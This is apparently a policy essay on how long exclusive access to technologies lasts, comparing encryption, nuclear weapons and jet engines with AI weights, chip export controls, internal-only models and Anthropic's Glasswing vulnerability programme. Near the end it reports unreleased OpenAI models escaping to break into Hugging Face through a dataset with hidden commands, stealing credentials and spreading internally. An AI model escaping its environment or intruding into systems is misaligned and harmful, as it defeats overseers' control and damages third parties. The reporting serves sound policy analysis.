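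Few of the countries that sought nuclear weapons managed alone, according to Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001). Boureston and Russell's *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation* goes further and finds that all nine nuclear states relied on people, information, equipment or technology from elsewhere. Both claims are compatible with Kemp's, partly because Kemp's fourteen cases concern centrifuges rather than finished weapons. A country in a hurry will also buy a part if it can, even if it could make the part itself in another five years. Import controls could then still delay a programme but not stop it.

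North Korea shows how hard it is to tell which account applies. Kemp and Joshua Pollack found evidence that the country could make key centrifuge parts itself, and inferred that sanctions and export controls had probably reached the limit of their usefulness. The Institute for Science and International Security replied that North Korea had recently imported restricted machine tools from China, according to Space Daily's *US think tank disputes NKorea nuclear progress report*. If so, it still depended on foreign machines to make the parts.

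So many countries can enrich uranium that technology alone can't explain why only nine have nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp points out that most countries with centrifuges never went on to build weapons. Italy and Sweden, for example, had good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, faced no threat serious enough to justify losing those relations, and had signed a treaty that made nuclear weapons disreputable. Kemp therefore wants governments to focus more on why states want the bomb. Kemp would still keep some controls because they restrict better centrifuges and other routes to a weapon, and make things harder for badly organised governments. Libya failed for that reason, and Iraq possibly did too.

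The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was short, but the group of nuclear states has stayed small for decades. According to Kemp, scarce technology helped keep it small for roughly the first 30 to 40 years. Since then, treaties, alliances and inspections have mattered more. These depend on each country remaining willing to go without nuclear weapons, and a government that feels threatened enough can change its mind.

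### Jet engines

In 1976 the British company Rolls-Royce sold China the right to make one of its military jet engines, together with the machinery, and agreed to teach it how to build them. Both sides expected production to start in about ten years. According to *Powering Proliferation*, a study by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the production line did not turn out home-grown engines until 2013, 37 years after the sale. Western arms embargoes after 1989 added to the difficulty, but Rolls-Royce continued to export parts for some time afterwards.

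Jet engines are hard to make partly because they leave little room for error. If the gap around a rotating part is off by a tenth of a millimetre, it can affect the whole system. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) adds that even a 0.1% chance of failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. An engine that works on a test stand may therefore still be years from service.

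*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) uses Chinese fighters to challenge the common view that a country can catch up cheaply by copying. It compares China with Germany before the First World War. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships and limited access to British technology. Germany matched the new design within three to five years, and its ships had better armour and rangefinders in some respects. At that time, an industrial country could copy a weapon if it had the money and factories, because much of the necessary knowledge was simple enough to write down or see in the finished product.

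China had far more help. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. Russia supplied engines and whole assembly lines, and Russian engineers worked in Chinese factories. From 2010 to 2015 China spent about $22 billion developing an engine for its combat aircraft. Yet its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017 with older, weaker engines because the intended one was not ready. A prototype of that engine had exploded on the ground in 2015. At one point the Chinese engines in an earlier fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 hours for those in the Russian aircraft it copied.

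Gilli and Gilli's main explanation is tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot fully put into words. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one version of a part will be easier to make than another without being able to say exactly why. Engineers develop this judgement by building things, testing them and finding out what goes wrong. A stolen drawing shows the final design but leaves out the versions that failed, and often why a particular alloy or tolerance matters. Someone who copies the drawing has to repeat much of the work to learn these things.

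The knowledge is also spread over large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a recent American fighter, so a single spy or defector could pass on only a small part of their combined knowledge. China's intelligence services seem to have understood this. Holderness and colleagues describe how Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer, tried to get Western aerospace experts not only to hand over data but also to talk to Chinese engineers in person.

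Even a technology's original owner can lose the tacit knowledge needed to make it. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a material it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. The makers had kept few records, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and more than $90 million, even though no foreign government or secrecy rule stood in the way. Similarly, the US Air Force found in 2017 that restarting production of its F-22 stealth fighter after a six-year break would cost about $10 billion.

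A country copying a technology also needs suitable tools and industries. In the Cold War a spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union illegally bought better machines from Japan's Toshiba, with Norwegian control systems. China could buy many of its machine tools openly, but Holderness and colleagues found that it still imported the most complex ones from countries such as Germany and Japan. It could therefore make all the parts of a jet engine but still relied on foreign machines to make some of them.

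Gilli and Gilli measure success by whether China equals the best American fighter, which is a demanding test. Large numbers of a somewhat worse aircraft might be enough for a war close to China's coast. They also concede that simpler weapons such as missiles are easier to develop, and China had given missiles priority for decades. They claim only that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, which leaves open whether it would eventually catch up.

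China has since made considerable progress. It publicly showed a J-20 with Chinese engines in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A*). The WS-15, the engine originally intended for the J-20, first flew on the aircraft in 2022, more than twenty years after development began. In December 2026 the upgraded J-20A made its air-show flying debut at a rehearsal in Zhuhai (Newdick, 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). China also presented a carrier fighter, the J-15T, with Chinese engines in place of Russian ones (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили*). At the same show, the state-owned engine maker displayed a powerful new engine called Tianshan and described its performance as internationally advanced. State television said that advanced Chinese fighters were already using it (Liang,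 2026, *China's new-generation high-thrust Tianshan turbofan engine reaches internationally advanced standards*).

These developments show that China depends much less on Russian engines than it did in 2018, when three of the four J-20s at the same air show flew with them. They are weaker evidence of quality, because the performance claims come from the manufacturer and state media, and an air show can't show how long an engine lasts. Around 2022, Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) still calls the J-20's move to the WS-15 a key question, along with how fast the air force is getting the aircraft.

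The F-22, whose engines let it cruise faster than sound, became operational in 2005. Even if China's newest engines now match them, the American lead lasted about twenty years, despite the stolen designs and the billions China spent. Holderness and colleagues put the historical lag for Chinese jet engines at roughly thirty years, but closer to fifteen for ship turbines, which use similar but simpler technology. The shorter lag for the simpler product fits Gilli and Gilli's theory and suggests that China's engineers need less time to catch up as they gain experience.

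## How far the historical cases apply to AI models

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as easily as people copied encryption programs in the 1990s, but the chips that run the model are physical goods that very few companies can make. Weights, hosted access and computing power therefore have different historical counterparts. The table compares all three with the older technologies on features that seem to have affected how long exclusivity lasted. The ratings are rough judgements.

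| Technology | Easy to copy? | Scarce physical inputs | Tacit knowledge | Suppliers and foreign availability | Cost of a fixed ability | Visibility of violations | How long exclusivity lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Yes | None | Little | Mostly American at first, hundreds of foreign products by 1999 | Fell fast | Low | Under 5 years for the method, at least 4 for mass-market products |
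| Accurate GPS signal | No | Satellites | Some | Very few systems, but many correction stations | Fell fast | High, since stations broadcast openly | 10 years for the public signal, in theory; the encrypted one is still exclusive |
| Supercomputers | No | Fast chips | Some | United States and Japan, clusters elsewhere | Fell fast | Low after a sale | 5 to 12 months for some speed limits |
| Secret exploits | Yes | None | Little | One known holder | Unclear | Low | About 5 years at most |
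| Nuclear weapons | No | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some | One country, later nine | Fell slowly | High at declared plants, low at secret ones | 4 years for one country, decades for a small group |
| Fighter engines | No | Alloys, machine tools | A great deal | A few countries | Fell slowly | Medium | About 20 years or more |
| AI model weights | Yes | None to copy, chips to run | Little to run, more to train | Several American and Chinese developers, some of which publish | Falls fast | Low | 7 months until an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview |
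| Hosted access to a model | Partly, by distillation | The provider's computers | Little | The same developers | Falls fast | Medium | Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the first day |
| Computing power for AI | No | Advanced chips | A great deal, in making chips | Very few chip makers, weaker Chinese chips | Falls steadily | Medium for shipments, low for remote use | US controls since 2022, with gaps |

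Model weights are most like encryption software and secret exploits, because a copy works as well as the original. Hosted access is closer to GPS, because the owner keeps the system that provides the service. Computing power gets cheaper, as it did in the supercomputer case, but making the newest chips takes the kind of accumulated skill that China lacked for jet engines.

American export controls have shifted their focus from model weights towards chips. In January 2025 the government created an export-control entry for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Four months later it said it would not enforce the rule that contained the entry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule deleted the entry in November 2026 and tightened the controls on chips. Chips are easier to control because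 customs officers can inspect shipments. SIPRI notes that officials may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove that somebody sent weights abroad, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

### Few cases, chosen by hand

Six historical cases cannot show which of these features matters most. Even if each of the six features were simply present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations. The features also tend to occur together. Fighter engines, for example, need scarce tools and tacit knowledge, few countries make them, and Western governments embargoed arms sales to China after 1989. Any one of these could explain much of China's delay.

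The cases are also famous ones, so the sample misses controls that worked without attracting attention. How long a control lasted depends on what counts as exclusive access. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but few countries got the bomb in the decades that followed, so the same case can support opposite conclusions about AI.

Demand for nuclear weapons also differs from demand for AI models. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but chose not to build nuclear weapons for political reasons, so the slow spread of these weapons was partly due to limited demand rather than scarcity. Hardly any government or company would decline a better AI model for political reasons.

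History is a better guide to how controls succeed or fail than to how long they last. The Rolls-Royce sale shows that a buyer can have the drawings and machinery for an engine and still be unable to make it for decades. That delay is no basis for estimating how many months access to an AI model could stay exclusive.

### A model that never leaves the building

There is a good argument that AI companies could restrict access more effectively than the encryption controls did. Netscape had to give every buyer a copy of its browser, and officials could not recall copies that had gone abroad. Anthropic, by contrast, can sell access to Mythos 5.2 for years without giving any customer the weights.

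But hosting protects only the hosted model. It did not stop Moonshot from publishing a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview within about seven months, and nobody has publicly shown that Moonshot stole any weights. To keep the capability exclusive, Anthropic would have needed every capable rival to withhold comparable models too.

In one respect, encryption was easier to control than AI, because American companies dominated the market for finished software. American companies also lead in AI, but a foreigner who cannot buy their best model can download a Chinese one that is several months behind. A single theft of a model's weights would also remove the control over access that a company keeps by hosting the model itself.

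### Chips as the scarce material

Supporters of chip controls hope that chips can be a bottleneck for AI, as enriched uranium was for nuclear weapons. A developer needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and more to serve it to many users. Rivals that cannot get enough chips should take longer to build a substitute.

The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 it began considering licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. In May the Commerce Department said in guidance that such sales had needed a licence since 2023.

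Chinese companies could also use the chips by renting time in a foreign data centre. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said its rule of 19 November was meant to stop them getting around the existing limits this way (BIS, 2026). As Morrison Foerster explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

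The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores almost 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so 760 is plenty for that, but probably far too few to train a competitive successor quickly. If several data centres work together as one, the rule counts their chips together, so a company cannot easily stay under the limit by splitting its chips between sites. The supercomputer rules had no good way to stop buyers from linking many small machines.

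The first reports suggest that the rule could hurt Chinese AI companies. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) says that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computers it trains its models on and prefers overseas providers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the combined effect of the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation as severe.

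A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at launch. Suppose a Moonshot model matches a five-month-old closed model when it comes out. With six months between releases, Moonshot's best model is between five and 11 months behind, or eight on average. With a year between them, it is between five and 17 months behind, or 11 on average. But attackers can use any company's model, so the wait for Moonshot's next release matters less to them if another developer publishes a good model in the meantime.

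This is still a forecast, since existing data centres have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, and Moonshot might keep some of its access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. That would be only slightly longer than the seven-month average since 2023 and well within the range Epoch AI has found.

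The record before November gives reasons for doubt. Fortune (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, approached the best American models about six months earlier than many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had expected. K3 appeared almost four years after the controls began. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 also challenged the view that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling American models.

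One explanation is that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. An expert quoted by DW says the chip limits forced them to be "more creative and efficient". In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. By the company's own assessment, a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. American developers can adopt an efficient design once it becomes known, so efficiency helps Chinese companies catch up more than it helps them take the lead.

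Another explanation is that the controls had gaps. If Moonshot trained K3 mostly on rented American chips, its success shows how much the old rules allowed, but it is little evidence of how well Moonshot would do without those chips. The November rule is a better test of that.

Chinese chips could eventually make such rules less important. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips. It offered more total computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time but used about four times as much electricity. As with the clusters of the 1990s, many weaker parts can replace fewer, better ones if China can make enough of them. Export controls on chip-making machines limit its production, and Ahmed still lists the immaturity of Chinese chip systems among the developers' problems.

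Even a complete cut-off of chips would not remove the models that anyone can already download. Attacks on simulated networks with Kimi K3.1 Pro were cheap, so an attacker with one target does not need many chips. A shortage of chips limits those who want to train a new model or attack thousands of networks at once. Computing power also keeps getting cheaper, so the government will have to keep deciding whether a limit set in 2026 still makes sense, as it did with supercomputers.

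### Models kept for internal use

A developer could go further than restricting its best model to a few partners and let nobody outside the company use it. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this in November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

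Their main concern was that the models were hard to control, but the policy would also make the models' abilities more exclusive. If outsiders cannot access a model, customers cannot jailbreak it, competitors cannot distil it, and no partner's contractor can lend out a login. Outsiders might not know what the model can do, although the companies have published some striking results. For example, Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

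Money is the main reason to expect a policy of withholding the best models to break down. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The companies use revenue to buy more computing power, which they need to stay ahead. A company that withholds its best model gives up some of that revenue to any rival that sells an equally good one, and the rival can spend it on chips.

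One way to reduce this conflict, which Mills describes, is for companies to keep their frontier models in-house and sell products built on them, for example in science or business. Anthropic already does something similar with Claude Security. But cheap open-weight models limit what a company can charge for a product based on anything less than its best model. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

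Models kept for internal use also need guarding. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An insider can steal a model even if it has no customers, and the model may get out of its test environment by itself. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Outsiders have few ways to check what a company does with such a model. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had unusually good access to Anthropic, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds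 up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. These reviews happened because Anthropic agreed to them, and a company that wanted to use a powerful model for its own advantage could refuse.

Internal use serves two of the three aims of restricted access, denial and a lead over rivals. It helps a hospital or a bank only if the company uses the model on that institution's behalf.

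### AI that speeds up AI research

A company that keeps its best model to itself can use it to build the next one. If the model makes research faster, the company might increase its lead over rivals that have only weaker models. None of the historical cases has a close equivalent. Engineers could not use a better fighter engine to design the next one, although they did use faster computers to help design faster computers.

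METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence that this has begun. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

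The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, as it would if its lead were growing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's own two less dramatic explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

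Researchers must have become much faster for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster than before, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each:

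pace ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

Doubling the pace with the same chips takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report 12.

The same formula implies that chips and research acceleration reinforce each other. A rival with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the chips for experiments would make discoveries at half the pace. If chip controls work, they could therefore preserve a lead even after other countries have good research models.

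Some research tasks are also hard to speed up. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has modelled how work other than coding limits the gains from faster coding. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding only doubles the pace. Cotra expects new ideas to become harder to find, so research will need more and more help from AI to keep accelerating.

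How much time a leader gains by speeding up depends on how soon followers speed up too. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and doubles its pace. If the follower keeps its old pace, after a year it needs 18 months to reach the leader's current level. If the follower instead doubles its pace after six months, when it reaches the level at which the leader did so, then at the end of the year it is still only six months behind. The gap in ability has doubled, however, because each month now brings twice as much progress.

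The second outcome is more likely if followers can also use AI researchers, either their own once their models are good enough or somebody else's. Either way, the leader's earlier abilities continue to spread. Faster research could therefore more plausibly give a country or company a lasting lead than let it permanently deny others a given ability. The cost of a given ability may even fall faster, since followers with AI researchers would need less time to reproduce it.

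The redactions in METR's assessment suggest another limit to the historical comparison. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that information would help competitors, some of Anthropic's advantage consists of facts that can be written down, which a spy could steal more easily than the experience of workers in a jet-engine factory.

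So far, when one company has taken the lead in AI, others have caught up. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents, which carry out long tasks. In each, one company jumped ahead and others worked out how to copy it. With each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model. However, three eras give only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by taste. The analysis also dates from August, before the new chip rule and METR's assessment, so the pattern may have changed since.

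### Signs that leads are lengthening

A lengthening lead will be hard to see at first, because lag is usually measured from when the leader reached the follower's present level. In the example where only the leader speeds up, testers measuring after a year would find a lag of nine months, but the follower would need 18 months, twice the measured lag, to reach the leader's new level.

Models also appear at irregular intervals and rarely have equal scores. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that comparing a follower with the next model above or below it gives a lag that is too short or too long, and prefers to fit a smooth line to each group. One late release proves little, so the following observations would be more convincing:

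- Several open-weight models in a row, from different developers, are more than about nine months behind at launch on hard hacking tests that their developers have not seen. The British estimate in July was 4 to 7 months.
- No open-weight model matches the best closed models of December 2026 by the end of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a match during that year.
- GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next major model come out late and are also further behind than their predecessors were at launch. A late but much better model would suggest that the developers had only chosen to wait.
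- Outside assessors find that research is speeding up at the leading companies but not at the companies trying to catch them. METR has published a detailed assessment of only one company, so a comparison would need similar access to several, including Chinese ones.
- Companies disclose when their internal models first reached dangerous levels of ability, and the time between those dates and the first open-weight match grows.

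## What defenders achieved during periods of early access

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The model also built an attack that forged certificates, the files a website uses to prove its identity, which could have let a criminal run a fake banking site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers had fixed the library by May, according to Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing. Devices containing the old version remained at risk until their manufacturers issued updates and their owners installed them.

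A newly found flaw has to go through five steps before users are safe:

1. Somebody confirms it by reproducing the fault and judging how serious it is.
2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write and test a repair.
4. They release the repair.
5. Users install it.

A head start doesn't protect anyone until the fifth step. The fourth step can increase the danger for a while, because the repair reveals the flaw. For this reason, people who find flaws by convention keep the details secret for 90 days after discovery or, if a repair comes out within that time, for about 45 days after the repair. Anthropic follows this convention.

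### What the partners found

The largest figures come from Glasswing's own participants. Anthropic reported on 22 May that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

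In October, Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical so far. Anthropic based the figures on a survey of only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, since the partners with the most to report were probably also the most likely to answer.

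Nobody outside the companies can tell what share of these flaws the partners have fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own software, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

There are some signs that repairs followed. Anthropic's May update reports that a Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This is probably the programme's clearest success. Mozilla could confirm the flaws, fix them and release the updates itself, and most copies of Firefox install updates automatically.

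### How many open-source flaws maintainers repaired

Open-source software is easier to follow. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) counts the flaws that its models have found in such software, including some found by models other than Mythos Preview. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
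| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not counted |

Maintainers had repaired 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that they had repaired 97 of 1,596, or 6%, as of 22 May.

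The low share is partly to be expected because some of the reports were recent, but many older ones had not led to a repair either. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have gone unrepaired for more than five months. The true share repaired could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some unannounced repairs and has since removed duplicate reports from its totals. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws still grew by about 21 a day and repairs by about three.

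Two days after the November count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had matched Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. By then, maintainers had known about some 4,450 unrepaired flaws for between a few days and several months. An attacker would have to find these flaws independently, and many are probably minor. But most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no repair available when defenders lost their head start over users of open-weight models.

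VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of repairs even lower, at 217. Its author, Patrick Garrity, thinks this looks like "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, took the number from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings that is separate from the dashboard. The ledger is evidently incomplete. It gained only 15 repairs between early September and early November, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. (The earlier total is reported in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026.) VulnCheck has also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger. The dashboard is therefore the better source, but Anthropic compiles it and has not reconciled it with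 the ledger.

### Where repairs get stuck

The first backlog builds up before maintainers are told about a flaw. Six security firms check candidate flaws for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed about a sixth of them. They had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the remainder were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that many others were real flaws it lacked the capacity to report, so maintainers could not use its findings to fix them.

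Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. This gets reports out sooner, but volunteers then have to identify the mistaken ones. In October Anthropic launched a scanning service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated the other six as low severity.

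VulnCheck uses this result to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but the two numbers measure different things. The security firms count a finding as real even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainer will not fix it. VulnCheck links the curl reports to the scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Programmers have also examined curl's code unusually closely for decades, so other projects may have more serious flaws left to find. But the curl figures are probably a better guide than Anthropic's to how much work a batch of unchecked reports creates.

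Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to fix first. In September, Garrity compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe.

Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches and were already dealing with many poor bug reports that other people had generated with AI. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws that were still unpatched, and the programme was only six weeks old, so the slowest repairs were still to come. Anthropic's initial support went mostly towards finding flaws. At the launch in April, it offered up to $100 million in free credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source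 security organisations.

Many Glasswing partners also use AI to write patches, but somebody still has to check them. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

There is much less data on whether users install the fixes. Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it. The WannaCry attack showed how long an available patch can go uninstalled. Some equipment, such as the custom-built industrial systems described by Cybersecurity Dive, cannot be patched at all. Its operators have to reduce the risk in other ways, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Other users depend on old versions of open-source packages that the maintainers no longer support, so they sometimes write their own patches.

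Attackers, meanwhile, can now use AI to create exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reports. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The convention of keeping a flaw's details secret for 45 days after it is fixed gives little protection when the fixed code is public.

Yet few known attacks have used the flaws that Anthropic found. By November VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of its 442 catalogue entries, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but the low count could also mean that users installed the fixes in time, that attackers had easier ways in, or that nobody noticed the attacks.

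### Would defenders have repaired the flaws anyway?

Glasswing has no comparison group of similar organisations that did the same work without Mythos Preview. The closest comparison is within Mozilla, which fixed over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The browser and its maker were the same, so the better model probably made a large difference. But Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, with a more promising tool and more practice.

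Bruce Schneier is more sceptical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust data they cannot check. That complaint is fair, particularly about the partners' totals. His denial is harder to accept as a general judgement on the model's hacking ability, because Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models in tests of break-ins and simulated attacks. But a model can be far better at attacking a network without being far better at finding flaws in code.

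Results from a public model give a better reason to doubt that exclusivity was essential. In the three weeks before Anthropic's May update, business customers used Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by then from Anthropic's reports. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix. Even so, having staff with the time and authority to change the code seems to have mattered more for repairs than having the best model.

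Other people were also finding some of the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck later noted that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two to well over 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. The rise therefore reflects repetition in Anthropic's list and is not evidence of rival discoveries, although VulnCheck treated it as a sign that others were finding the flaws first.

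A fairer test would compare the first 50 organisations in Glasswing with the roughly 150 that joined two months later. Outsiders could do this if Anthropic published each group's repairs month by month. The comparison would still be imperfect because Anthropic did not choose the groups at random. The first group included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, which have large security teams and can push updates to huge numbers of machines, so their results are a poor guide to what a small hospital would do with the same model.

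The most important result of the repairs is the number of attacks they prevented, which is almost impossible to observe. If a company closes a hole before anyone uses it, there is nothing to record. Anthropic does describe one fraud that was stopped, though the case didn't involve repairing software. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after somebody had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This case was visible because the fraud was already under way.

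### Defenders without early access

Some of what the partners learned reached other organisations. Quartz (2026) reports that large American banks with Mythos Preview passed findings on to community and regional banks. Anthropic's rules had originally made this difficult by requiring partners to keep findings inside the programme. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others", according to Quartz. By early June Anthropic had changed the rule to let partners share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards.

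Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, was relying on ordinary access to AI when unreleased OpenAI models broke into its systems in July 2026. The models uploaded a dataset containing hidden commands, which ran when one of the company's servers processed the data and gave the models a way in. They collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

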